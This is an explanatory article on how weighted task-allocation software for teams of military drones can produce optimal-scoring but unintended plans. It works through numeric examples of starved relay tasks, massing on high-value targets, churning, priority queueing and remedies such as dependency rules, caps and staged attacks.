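# Starved tasks and other optimal but unintended allocations in teams of uncrewed vehicles

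## Weighted task allocation and how an optimal plan can be the wrong one

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which vehicle in a team does which task, and when. A team of uncrewed vehicles, such as drones, robot boats or ground robots, may have to search an area, track a target, strike it, check the damage and relay radio traffic in a single mission. A person can assign these tasks by hand for two or three vehicles, but for larger teams software usually does it while a human operator supervises. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported progress on one such system, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is meant to let a single operator direct a mixed fleet.

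Most allocation software gives each task a weight, set by a person, based on how much the task counts. A program then looks for the assignment with the highest weighted total, called the score or objective function. The highest-scoring plan can still be one that the person who set the weights would reject on sight. Such a plan is an unintended optimum. Vehicles may crowd onto the most valuable target, or swap tasks so often that they finish very little. A necessary task with a low weight, such as area search or radio relay, may never get a vehicle.

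### The score and the solver

In its simplest form the software solves this problem:

maximise J = Σⱼ wⱼ · rⱼ(nⱼ), subject to Σⱼ nⱼ ≤ N

Here j runs over the tasks, N is the number of vehicles in the team, and nⱼ is the number the plan sends to task j. The term rⱼ(nⱼ) is the expected result of sending that many, such as the probability of destroying the target in a strike or the amount of ground the vehicles cover in a search. The weight wⱼ puts these results on one scale, and J is the score. The condition on the right stops the plan from using more vehicles than the team has.

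Military researchers call the strike version the weapon-target assignment problem. In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) give each target a priority weight, multiply it by the probability that the target survives every weapon in the plan, add the cost of the weapons and minimise the total. Apart from the weapon costs, this is equivalent to maximising expected damage, which is how *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states the problem. The same form can be used for tasks other than strikes. In *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (2026), every task has its own benefit function, which gives the value of sending a particular mix of robots to it.

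Schumacher, Chandler and Rasmussen (2002), in *Task Allocation for Wide Area Search Munitions*, chose weights for small flying munitions that search for targets, classify them, attack them and then check the damage. An attack's score is the probability that the target was identified correctly, times the probability of destroying it, times the target's value. Two further factors favour vehicles that can arrive soon and vehicles that already have the job. For a munition with a full tank, searching scores as much as killing a target of the most valuable type. The search score falls linearly as the fuel runs down, which tends to send munitions with little fuel left to the targets and keep the others searching. Schumacher and colleagues call the choice of weights one of the critical questions of the method and note that different values suit different situations. A weak warhead, for example, makes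 the damage check far more important.

Each vehicle also has its own limits. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues, 2011) lists four: the vehicle's equipment, the time windows in which tasks are open, the minimum time between tasks set by its speed and turning radius, and its fuel. The paper also states that its planner need not serve every task, because doing so may be impossible. A task without a vehicle adds zero to the sum, so leaving it out lowers the sum only by the points it would have earned, however necessary the task was.

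Some planners compute the whole assignment in one place, while others spread the work over the team, as in the consensus-based bundle algorithm that Choi, Brunet and How introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). Each vehicle bids the amount that a task would add to its own score, and the vehicles exchange bids until they agree on who does what.

Either way, the software has to replan, solving the problem again as the mission changes. Schumacher's munitions replan whenever one of them finds a target or a known target changes status. In the simulator that Clare, Cummings and colleagues used for *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), a button flashed whenever the planner had a plan that scored at least 5 per cent better than the current one. The weights, though, normally stay the same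 during replanning. Clare and colleagues call such planners "brittle" because designers fix the variables and weights beforehand and missions then change.

### Six drones and four tasks

A commander has six drones. Target A is worth 100 and target B is worth 40, and each drone that goes to a target destroys it with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Searching for new targets is worth 8 per drone. Having one drone fly as a radio relay is worth 5, and a second relay adds nothing.

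The marginal value of a task is how much one more vehicle on it adds to the score. The first drone on A adds 50. The second helps only in the half of cases where the first fails, so it adds 25, and each further drone adds half as much as the one before.

| Task | 1st drone | 2nd drone | 3rd drone | 4th drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Target B | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
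| Search | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Relay | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since the values never rise from left to right, the best plan takes the six largest entries, which are 50, 25, 20, 12.5, 10 and 8. That puts three drones on A, two on B, one on search and none on relay, for a score of 87.5 + 30 + 8 = 125.5. This is the exact maximum. Of the 49 ways to spread all six drones over the four tasks, the second-best plan (four on A, two on B) scores 123.75.

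Now suppose that hills cut the command post off from target B and from the search area. Unless a relay is flying, the drones cannot get clearance to strike B and their search reports reach nobody, so neither task is worth anything. The weights do not account for this. The plan with the best score has no relay, so it loses the 30 points from B and the 8 from search, and its actual value is 87.5.

Moving the search drone to relay lowers the score to 122.5. The plan is then really worth 117.5, the value of the strikes on A and B. (The relay's own 5 points drop out, because a relay has no worth apart from what it lets the others do.)

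| Drones on A / B / search / relay | Score | Real worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2 / 1 / 0 | 125.5 | 87.5 |
| 3 / 2 / 0 / 1 | 122.5 | 117.5 |
| 6 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

So the software selects a plan that scores 3 points higher but is worth 30 points less. Any relay weight above 8 would have prevented this here, but no single weight is right in every case, because the relay is worth 30 when two drones are heading for B and nothing when all six go to A. A fixed weight cannot express the value of an enabling task like the relay, whose worth lies mostly in making other tasks possible.

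Whitten and colleagues handle such cases by expressing the dependence as a rule that the planner may not assign one task unless it also assigns another. With that rule in the six-drone problem, no plan without a relay can score above 98.4, and the relay plan scores much higher. The situation is realistic. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports an announcement by the American company Shield AI that its software had used one drone as an airborne relay in a test in Oklahoma while reassigning targets among faster strike drones. This is the company's account of its own trial, so it illustrates the set-up but is weak evidence of performance.

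### Massing, starvation and churning

The six-drone plan is a case of starvation, the indefinite neglect of a task with a positive weight because something else always scores higher. The natural measure of starvation is the longest time that a task goes unserved, which researchers who work on robot patrols call "worst idleness". *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) defines it as the maximum, over all the cells of a map, of the time a cell has gone without a visit, and uses it alongside the average over all cells. The maximum is the better measure to watch because a team can have an excellent average even if no robot has seen one corner all day. Two common countermeasures are ageing, which raises a task's weight the longer it waits, and floors, which guarantee a task at least a given number of vehicles.

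Massing means sending more vehicles to a high-scoring target than the mission as a whole warrants. The share of vehicles on the top target is evidence of massing only when it exceeds the share in a plan the commander would have preferred. In the example, the bad plan and the good one both send three drones, half the team, to the top target, so there is no massing.

Churning is the repeated reassignment of vehicles between tasks for little or no gain in work done. Schumacher and colleagues saw it in their simulation of eight munitions, where the planner three times pulled a vehicle off its search path to make an attack, then sent it back to searching before it arrived. Small differences in the calculated path length from one replanning to the next were enough to change the assignment.

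Reassignments per vehicle-hour is the obvious measure of churning, and also the easiest of the three to misread. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated ten rescue drones with short-range radios. When the drones used the bundle auction with nothing to protect a drone's current task, the median run had 660 transfers of tasks between drones, compared with 19 under Liu and Zhang's own method. Over missions of about twenty minutes, that is roughly 200 reassignments per vehicle-hour against 5. Wasted travel differed much less, at 55 kilometres against 45. Part of the reason is that a drone that loses one task in the auction also gives up every task queued behind it, and each of those counts as a transfer even though the drone may not have changed course. Liu and Zhang note this counting problem but still, reasonably, take the gap as a sign of real instability. A reassignment count should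 always come with some measure of wasted travel or of work completed.

### Telling an unintended optimum from its look-alikes

A strange plan is an unintended optimum if it has the highest score, the person who set the weights prefers another plan that the same vehicles could have carried out, and that person had not knowingly accepted the difference between the two. A plan that fails any one of these conditions can look much the same on a map.

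A plan may be bad because the solver failed to find the optimum. Weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, which in practice means that exact methods take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and Mammadov and colleagues describe how this has led the field to use heuristics. Alighanbari, in *Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments* (2004), likewise found exact assignment too slow for drones in flight and replaced it with a faster, near-optimal method. The bundle auction guarantees at least 50 per cent of the best possible score if tasks have diminishing returns, and Whitten and colleagues report over 90 per cent in simulation.

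Scoring the plan the commander wanted shows whether the fault lies in the solver or in the score. If that plan scores higher than the software's plan, the solver missed it. If it scores lower, a better solver will not help, because the score ranks the wanted plan below the one the software chose. In the six-drone case the wanted plan reaches 97.6 per cent of the maximum score, so a solver that accepts slightly suboptimal plans might have found it, but a perfect solver never will.

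Broken communication can produce an effect similar to massing. Liu and Zhang describe how groups of drones that have lost contact with one another all set off for the same distant, high-value task. The cause here is stale information, which leads each group to plan as if the others did not exist.

A task can also go undone because there are too few vehicles, as sometimes happened in Clare's simulator and happens in real operations. Adding vehicles shows whether that is the cause. The six-drone planner would send a seventh drone to search, because searching adds 8 to the score and relaying adds 5. With sixty drones, fifty-five would be searching and none relaying, as long as each extra searcher still added 8. The relay task is therefore starved, since no number of extra drones would fill it. In the good plan, the neglected task is search, and that is only a shortage, because a seventh drone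 would cover it.

Unintended allocations are hardest to distinguish from deliberate risk. Armies have long taught commanders to concentrate forces on what matters and go thin elsewhere. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (October 2022) lists mass and economy of force as linked principles of war, and economy of force requires "deliberately accepting risk in selected areas" to gain superiority in others. (Maxwell's *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* noted the release of a newer edition.) An unwatched sector or many drones sent to one target may therefore be what the commander ordered.

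It matters whether anybody decided to do without a relay. A commander who made that choice knowingly would send all six drones at A, for a real worth of 98.4. The software's plan is worth less because it assigns half the team to strikes and reports that achieve nothing. According to the same U.S. Army manual, commanders never leave a subordinate element without a purpose, but three drones in the software's plan have none.

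In practice, the commander's intention has to come from a record or from asking the commander. Asking afterwards is risky because people readily disown a gamble once it has failed. The fair question is whether the commander would have rejected the plan based on what they knew when the software produced it.

### Kinds of evidence

Only a calculation, like the one in the six-drone example, can prove that a plan maximizes its score. It cannot show that anyone uses weights like these, and a one-shot calculation cannot show churning because it does not model changes over time.

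Simulation adds movement, fuel, radio range and hundreds of replannings, but it covers only what the programmer included. Liu and Zhang's simulated drones fly in straight lines, never break down and never run out of energy. Schumacher and colleagues ran one scenario with their remedy for churning and one without, and concede that a careful evaluation would need many randomised runs.

The definition depends partly on whether a person would reject the plan, which neither method can determine. Testing that requires experiments with operators, such as the one in which Clare and colleagues had thirty people supervise four simulated vehicles. Only one of the thirty had any military service, and each session lasted twenty minutes, with no lives at stake.

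Ukraine's wartime practice of awarding points to drone units for their strikes puts explicit weights on targets and lets the units respond to them. Because people do the maximising, it is a better test of Goodhart's law (a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure) than of any particular algorithm.

Militaries do not usually publish logs of what their drone software assigned, so long records of weighted allocation under scarcity have to come from other systems, such as nuclear targeting, ambulance dispatch and computer schedulers. Computer schedulers have the cleanest data but are the least like drones.

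## What calculation shows about massing on the highest-scoring targets

The simplest way to produce massing is to leave diminishing returns out of the score. In the six-drone example, targets A and B are worth 100 and 40, and each drone has a 0.5 chance of destroying its target. If the score adds 50 for every drone sent to A and 20 for every drone sent to B, however many are already on the way, all six go to A because each adds more there. The score is then 300, three times what the target is worth. The expected value destroyed is 98.4, whereas sending four drones to A and two to B would give 123.75.

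Linear scores like this are used because solvers handle them quickly. RAND's *The Weapons Mix Problem* (Pernin and Moore, 2005) describes a planning tool for the US Army that assigned fire missions to targets. Its score assumes that expected kills rise in proportion to the number of missions, which Pernin and Moore say they needed to keep the model linear. In their illustration, two missions with an expected kill value of 0.6 each against a target count as 1.2 kills. For a single target and independent missions, the true figure is 0.84. The score could keep rising for a target that was almost certainly dead, so Pernin and Moore capped the number of kills the tool could plan against each target.

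### Massing under the correct formula

The weapon-target assignment problem uses a formula without this error. Mammadov and colleagues trace the problem to a 1958 paper in which A. Manne minimised the expected value of the surviving targets. Researchers have since developed many versions of it, and Vladimir Norkin's *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* cites a survey of nine static and ten dynamic models.

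Suppose n drones attack a target at the same moment and each destroys it with probability p, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of destroying the target is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The nth drone makes a difference only if the other n − 1 fail, so its marginal value on a target worth V is V · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Massing survives this correction. If p is the same for both targets it cancels out, and A takes its nth drone before B gets its first as long as

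V_A · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ > V_B

The factor (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that A survives the drones already assigned to it. The software keeps adding drones to A until that chance falls to V_B / V_A. With weights of 100 for A and 3 for B, it assigns nothing to B until the chance of destroying A reaches 97 per cent. An operator who entered 3 to mean "minor, but do it" has unknowingly set that threshold.

| Weights of A and B | Certainty about A before B gets a drone | Drones on A first, p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
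|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 40 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 and 10 | 90% | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 and 3 | 97% | 16 | 6 | 3 |

Less reliable vehicles mass more, because the target is more likely to survive each one, so the expected gain from sending another falls more slowly. Real values of p can be low. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the defence analyst Federico Borsari, puts the effectiveness of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are piloted by live video, at 20 to 50 per cent. Against heavily modified armoured vehicles, crews need 10 to 15 drones on average. If they send drones one at a time until one succeeds, that implies a p of about 0.07 to 0.1. At p = 0.1, with weights of 100 for A and 3 for B, the optimal allocation would send 34 drones to A before sending one to B.

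This holds only when the drones are equally unreliable against both targets. If only A is hard to destroy, an easier target can get a drone first, even if it is worth less. At p = 0.1, the first drone on A adds 10, while the first drone on a target worth 40 with p = 0.5 adds 20, so that target gets the first drone.

The optimal plan can also score only slightly higher than the alternative. With weights of 100 and 3 and p = 0.5, six drones on A score 98.44, while five on A and one on B score 98.38. Raising B's weight to 3.2 or p to 0.52 makes the second plan better. Nobody knows either number that precisely in the field, so the software leaves B without a drone because of a difference far smaller than the error in its inputs. If the planner displayed near-ties, the commander could settle them with almost no loss in score.

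### Failures that hit every drone at once

The formula assumes that drones fail independently, but jamming, bad weather or a wrong target location can defeat a whole group together. Suppose that jamming defeats every drone sent to a target 30 per cent of the time, and that one drone's overall chance of success is still 0.5. Without jamming, a drone must then succeed with probability 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The overall chance that n drones destroy the target is 0.7 × (1 − 0.286ⁿ).

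| Drones on the target | Chance if failures are independent | Chance with shared jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The chance of success against A cannot exceed 0.7, however many drones are sent. With weights of 100 for A and 3 for B, the fourth drone on A now adds 1.2 points and the first on B adds 1.5, so three drones should go to A before any go to B, half the number the standard formula gives. A test that sends drones singly would not reveal this limit, since one drone's chance of success is 0.5 with or without it.

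Missile defence analysts have long worried about this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* warns about "common-mode" failures, where one fault affects every interceptor, and argues that extra interceptors help only if their kill probabilities are independent. That is slightly too strong, since the second drone in the table still adds 14 points. *Defense in Depth* (2019) states more exactly that quantity becomes a worse substitute for quality as failures become more dependent. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, separates the interceptor's single-shot kill probability from the probability of detecting, tracking and classifying the warhead. This matters because a warhead the defence never detects survives however many interceptors are available.

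There is little data on how correlated drone failures are. The Small Wars Journal model lets the success rate vary from campaign to campaign. Against protected armour, 1,000 FPV attacks with a mean success rate of 19 per cent yield about 140 kills in a poor campaign and 244 in a good one. If the attacks were independent and the rate fixed at 19 per cent, they would yield between about 174 and 206 kills four times out of five. The extra spread comes from a coefficient that Borsari chose, so it illustrates the effect of correlated failures but does not measure it.

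### Duplication between vehicles that do not share information

Drones that have lost contact with one another, like the groups that Liu and Zhang describe, can also converge on one target. *Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) compares the extremes of communication within a group of attacking aircraft. With poor communication, each attacker picks a target at random, so some targets get two attackers and weapons are wasted, while with good communication the attackers spread their weapons evenly.

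Six drones face six equal targets, and each drone destroys the target it attacks with probability p = 0.5. If each drone has its own target, the team destroys three on average. If each picks a target at random, the team destroys 2.44 on average, and about two targets get no drone at all.

Restoring communication fixes this kind of pile-up but not one that the score rewards. Under the linear score at the start of this section, six drones in perfect contact would still all go to A. The scoring test that distinguishes solver faults from flaws in the score also works here, because a pile-up caused by lost communication scores worse than a spread-out plan.

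Contact alone is not quite enough if vehicles act on each other's bids carelessly. Two drones may each calculate that they would add 50 points at A, but together they add only 75. Mammadov and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one change per target in each round. Bids on different targets can be accepted in the same round because their gains add up exactly.

There is little field evidence on this. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams from the US service academies flew swarms of up to 25 drones against each other. Teams could send each drone after its nearest enemy or use a global rule that prevented two drones from targeting the same enemy. The global rule did better, but the paper gives no figure for the gain. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British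 defence think tank RUSI, mentions evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, flown without mission-planning software, are less efficient than smaller salvos. Duplicated attacks on the same targets could explain this, but so could crowding or stronger air defences around the larger salvos' targets.

### When massing is what the commander wants

A commander may need to be nearly certain of destroying one target, such as a missile launcher about to fire. If each drone has a probability p = 0.5 of destroying it, five drones give a 96.9 per cent chance and six give 98.4, so a requirement of 97 per cent takes all six. Norkin argues that expected value may be a poor guide when some targets must be hit almost for certain, and adds a constraint that the chance of destroying target i must be at least 1 − εᵢ. Planners have set such requirements in practice, most notoriously in the 1960 US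 plan for nuclear war.

A 97 per cent rule and weights of 100 and 3 both put six drones on A. The rule is much better, because anyone can read it and object to it, and because B's weight can then reflect what B is worth. But the rule still relies on the formula's assumption of independence. With the shared jamming above, software using the standard formula would report that six drones satisfy the rule when the real chance is 70 per cent.

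Concentrating fire can also be optimal when all the targets have the same value. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who fires a fixed number of shots per round and sees after each round which threats remain. One case has three threats and three rounds of three shots, and a single shot fails against the threats with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. To maximise the chance of stopping all three, the defender should open with two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, which would look like massing to an observer who saw only the first round. A later shot will almost certainly stop the easiest threat, while the hardest needs as many attempts as possible.

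Sometimes the best opening instead leaves the hardest threat alone. This happens with four threats, three shots per round and a two-round deadline, when a shot fails with probability 0.8 against the hardest threat and 0.4 against each of the others. The best opening is then to fire one shot at each of the three easier threats.

### What the remedies cost

The first repair to make is to put diminishing returns into the score, which recovers 25 points of real value in the opening example. This takes less computation than the popularity of linear scores suggests. Norkin approximates the curve with straight segments, as closely as the user wants, so that standard solvers for linear problems with whole-number variables can handle it. Pernin and Moore note that a simple change to their tool would allow such segments. Getting the inputs is harder, because the planner needs a value of p for every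 pairing of vehicle and target, plus an estimate of shared failure that few users will have. The repair also does not change any massing that comes from the weights.

Some scores also subtract a fixed amount for each vehicle used, which can reduce the number of drones sent but does not spread them across targets. With weights of 100 and 3 and 2 subtracted per drone, the sixth drone stays at base, because it would add only 1.56 at A or 1.5 at B. In one engagement simulated by Clark and colleagues, a standard rule that sends every spare defender to the nearest remaining attacker used all ten defenders. An optimiser that minimised the total distance flown, subject to a limit on each attacker's chance of survival, used five. This is a single example, and they warn that the optimisation may be too slow to run in real time.

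A cap on vehicles per target is easier to explain and doesn't require a value of p. The simplest cap is one. Schumacher and colleagues had built an earlier planner this way, but it could not send a second munition to check the damage until the attack was over, which they call inefficient. Their replacement enters each target twice, once to attack and once to check, so that two vehicles set off together. Mammadov and colleagues compared their own method with an auction that allows one weapon per target, and the auction gave consistently worse plans on randomly generated problems. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the problems often had far more weapons than targets, and a cap of one then leaves most weapons idle. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) allows several defenders per attacker because the planner has to work whichever side has more drones.

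Looser caps reduce expected value less, but the size of the loss depends on things the planner may not know. With weights of 100 and 40, a cap of three on A lowers expected value by 1.25 points. With weights of 100 and 3, it lowers it by 8.3. If the 30 per cent shared jamming is added to that second case, the capped plan becomes better by about half a point. A cap is in effect a crude safeguard in case failures are not independent, and it loses the most expected value when they are independent and the target really does warrant six drones.

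Pernin and Moore tested their own cap on an invented battlefield. When the tool could plan up to twice as many kills in a map square as there were targets, its plan was worth 580 points. When it could plan kills for at most half the targets in a square, fire spread to squares that had received none, and the total fell to 175. The looser cap let the tool count kills of targets that were already dead. If some of the 580 points came from such kills, the drop overstates the loss caused by the tighter cap.

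Sending drones in stages, with a check between stages, achieves more with the same number of drones. Sending them at A one at a time and stopping at the first success keeps the 98.4 per cent chance of a six-drone salvo but uses only 1.97 drones on average, and the rest can go to B. (Norkin's formula gives 1.875 because it omits the case in which all six miss.) With weights of 100 for A and 40 for B, the best single salvo destroys targets worth 123.75 points on average, while sending one drone at a time, first at A and then at B, destroys 134.1. Two waves of three reach 130.9 if the first sends two drones to A and one to B and the second goes wherever it adds most. A single check therefore provides about 70 per cent of the gain from checking after every drone.

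Staging also reveals failures that affect all the drones. After three misses at A in the jamming example, there is a 95 per cent chance that jamming was responsible. If the jamming continues, a fourth drone has less than a 4 per cent chance of hitting A, and the commander would do better to send it elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues prove that when a defender must stop every one of a set of identical threats, the best policy is to spread shots evenly over the survivors in each round. This holds whether the aim is to finish quickly, to be sure of finishing by a deadline or to avoid wasting shots. Spreading shots evenly requires neither weights nor a value of p. But the result assumes that all threats count the same, so it does not apply to a list with one headquarters and ten trucks.

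Attacking in waves takes time and requires good information. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) notes that this approach, known as shoot-look-shoot, depends on the engagement and on a fast, accurate assessment of the first shot. A check may take up a vehicle, as it does for Schumacher's munitions, and if it wrongly reports a wreck as a live target, the team sends another drone to it. Ukrainian crews have also struck disabled vehicles again, though more for points than because of faulty checks. The targets may also leave between waves. In the example with weights of 100 and 40, two waves of three do better than the single salvo only if the chance that both targets get away during the wait is below one in five.

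## What calculation shows about tasks that are never served

Massing happens at the top of the task list, while a task at the bottom can have a positive weight and still never get a vehicle. A weight only determines how a task ranks against others that need doing at the same time. If another task outranks it every time the software plans, a weight of 5 has the same effect as a weight of zero. This can happen because more important work takes up nearly all of the vehicles' time, because replanning keeps putting the task off, or because the weight leaves out what the task makes possible elsewhere.

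### Overload under strict priority

Suppose one drone handles both targets and inspections. Targets have strict priority, so a new one interrupts any inspection in progress, and the drone goes back to inspecting only when no targets are left. Tasks arrive at random and take ten minutes on average. The load of each class, ρ₁ for targets and ρ₂ for inspections, is the share of the drone's time that the class needs.

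Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a task's arrival to its completion. Inspections never delay a target, so a target takes (1/μ) / (1 − ρ₁), where 1/μ is the average length of a task. The lecture notes *The M/M/1 system with priorities* find the figure for the low class by subtraction. If both classes have the same exponential distribution of task lengths, the order of service does not change the average number of unfinished tasks. Subtracting the unfinished targets from that total leaves the unfinished inspections, and dividing by the rate at which inspections arrive gives their average time:

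(1/μ) / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

| Load from targets | Load from inspections | Average time for a target | Average time for an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 50 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 67 minutes | 1,333 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 minutes | no limit |

Raising the target load, the share of the drone's time that targets need, from 0.8 to 0.85 takes only one extra target every three hours and twenty minutes, but it adds almost fourteen hours to the average wait for an inspection. At a load of 0.95, the drone has half the time it needs for inspections, so an inspection requested ten hours into the mission starts at about hour twenty, even if the drone always does the oldest inspection first. If targets need all of the drone's time, inspections eventually stop.

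The weights do not appear in the formula, so under strict priority an inspection weighted 19 waits exactly as long as one weighted 1 when targets are weighted 20.

Priority redistributes delay without adding to it. If the drone took tasks in order of arrival, at loads of 0.8 for targets and 0.1 for inspections, both kinds of task would take 100 minutes on average. Priority cuts this to 50 minutes for targets and raises it to 500 for inspections, but the overall average stays at 100 because there are eight targets to each inspection. A second drone would shorten both waits, so the delay comes from a shortage of vehicles, and the priority rule only determines how it is divided between the two kinds of task.

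The same thing happens in larger teams. *An Infinite Dimensional Model for a Many Server Priority Queue* (2017) analyses several servers facing tasks with many priority levels, where less important tasks never affect more important ones. The backlog of tasks below a cut-off priority grows without limit. If six drones have enough work for eight and priorities are spread evenly, the cut-off is a quarter of the way up from the lowest priority.

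These formulas assume that interrupting a task takes no time. Ramakrishna, Peng and Scully (2026), in *Priority Scheduling in the M/G/1 with Preemption Overhead*, point out that queueing theorists almost never account for the time an interruption takes, and they analyse a queue in which pausing or resuming a job takes time. If a target arrives while the server is resuming a job, the resumption fails and the server has to repeat it later.

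If the drone needs five minutes to fly back to an interrupted inspection, an average inspection in the model takes up about 16 minutes of the drone's time instead of ten when the target load is 0.8. At a target load of 0.85, the two classes together need about 101.5 per cent of the drone's time, so the delay grows without limit instead of staying at the 1,333 minutes in the table.

Letting the drone finish each task it starts removes the flights caused by interruptions. With a load of 0.8 from targets and 0.1 from inspections, the lecture notes' formula for queues without interruptions gives 55 minutes for targets and 460 for inspections. Inspections gain little from this if interruptions add no flights, but a lot if each interruption adds one.

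### A task that is always next in the plan

A task can starve even when the vehicle isn't busy. Suppose a target appears near a drone's base every 20 minutes and takes two minutes to handle, so targets need only a tenth of the drone's time. The drone also has to photograph a bridge 25 minutes' flight away, and taking the photograph lasts one minute. A target is worth 20 points and the photograph 5. The planner takes 1 per cent off a task's points for every minute before the drone would start it, and it replans whenever a target appears.

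The drone deals with the first target, sets off for the bridge at minute 2 and is 18 minutes out when the next target appears. Turning back and photographing the bridge afterwards scores 16.4 + 2.75 = 19.15, while carrying on to the bridge and then returning for the target scores 4.65 + 13.4 = 18.05, so the drone turns back. It reaches the target at minute 38 and finishes at minute 40, just as another appears. It deals with that one, leaves again at minute 42, and at minute 60 the planner recalls it from the same spot, seven minutes short of the bridge. The drone never takes the photograph, although every plan includes it and is the best available given the known tasks.

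The recalls are bad for the targets too, because every second target waits 18 minutes for the drone to return. If the drone had carried on at minute 20, two targets would have waited 33 and 15 minutes, a total of 48, and the drone could then have stayed at base. With the recalls, the targets have waited a total of 54 minutes by the third recall.

Psaraftis (1980) dealt with this problem in dial-a-ride, a service that collects passengers on request. The algorithm replans the route after every new request and optimises only over the requests it already has. Its objective includes passengers' dissatisfaction, which rises in proportion to their waiting and riding time, but Psaraftis still relied on separate priority rules to prevent the vehicle from putting off a passenger indefinitely.

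Robot planners are vulnerable in the same way if they redo the whole plan at each change. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) describes a framework in which a delay, a failure or a new task can lead a central monitor to replan all pending tasks. A task's place in the old plan then does not by itself protect it.

One protection is to require each new plan to make progress toward a required goal. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012) describes a controller that collects as much reward as it can while ensuring that each new plan ends closer to such a goal than the previous plan did. A similar rule for the drone would forbid any new plan that reaches the bridge later than the old one. At minute 20, the old plan reaches the bridge at minute 27, and turning back would delay that until minute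 65, so the drone has to carry on. The rule lowers the score by 1.1 points at that moment.

*Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020) tested this kind of control on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting a base, a survey point, a reporting point and a supply point in turn. Rewards that varied randomly between 10 and 25 points were scattered around the map. The robot collected them along the way, but none was large enough to make it abandon the visits. Its progress went backwards whenever changes in the environment made the required task impossible, so such a rule guarantees service only while the task is feasible. The rule also delays urgent work. A missile launcher that appeared at minute 20 would wait 33 minutes to be photographed unless an operator could override the rule.

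### Tasks that make other tasks possible

In the six-drone example, the relay gets no drone because it earns only 5 points itself, while another searcher would earn 8. Over a longer mission, the same flaw can starve a task with a high weight.

Suppose a drone's tasks each carry a penalty for every minute they wait: 20 points for a strike, 5 for an inspection and 1 for placing a radio repeater on a ridge. The drone can't carry out the strike until it has placed the repeater, which takes ten minutes. Each inspection also takes ten minutes, and a new one arrives every ten minutes. A planner that compares only the tasks the drone could start now will choose an inspection over the repeater every time. It ignores the strike's penalty because the drone can't start the strike yet, so the drone never places the repeater or carries out the strike.

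Placing the repeater and then striking would put the drone two inspections behind permanently, which would lose 10 points a minute, but it would end a loss of 21 points a minute. The planner finds this solution if it treats the repeater and the strike as a single 20-minute job that loses 21 points for each minute of delay. Dividing the 21 points by the 20 minutes of work gives 1.05, compared with 0.5 for an inspection.

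Someone has to specify in the planner that one task depends on the other, as Whitten and colleagues do with their dependency rules. This is easy for a repeater that a particular strike needs, but harder when the dependence comes from hills, weather or jamming that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

### How delay is priced

If a vehicle does task A before task B, B waits for as long as A takes, and the reverse holds if B goes first. A should therefore go first if its cost per minute of delay, divided by its length, is higher than B's. Queueing theorists call ranking jobs this way the c-mu rule, because they write the cost as c and the rate of work, which is one divided by the average length, as μ. In *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, Van Mieghem (1994) credits Cox and Smith (1961) with what seems to be the first proof for jobs that arrive at random.

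Unlike a ranking by weight alone, the rule takes account of a task's length. A two-minute inspection with a weight of 5 points a minute has an index of 2.5, so it goes ahead of a ten-minute strike with a weight of 20 points a minute, which has an index of 2. A task can also starve because it is long. *Clairvoyant* (2026) describes a scheduler for language model requests that takes the shortest request first, and notes that a long request may wait indefinitely if short ones keep coming.

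The c-mu rule does not depend on how long a task has already waited. A task that has waited three days costs the same per minute as it did on arrival, so its priority has not risen. When waiting costs are constant, strict priority is the best policy, and under a heavy enough load it starves low-priority tasks. For the drone with loads of 0.8 and 0.1, suppose each unfinished target costs 20 points a minute and each unfinished inspection costs 5. Giving targets priority leaves an average of four targets and five inspections unfinished at any time, which costs 105 points a minute. Serving tasks in order of arrival leaves an average of eight targets and one inspection unfinished, which costs 165.

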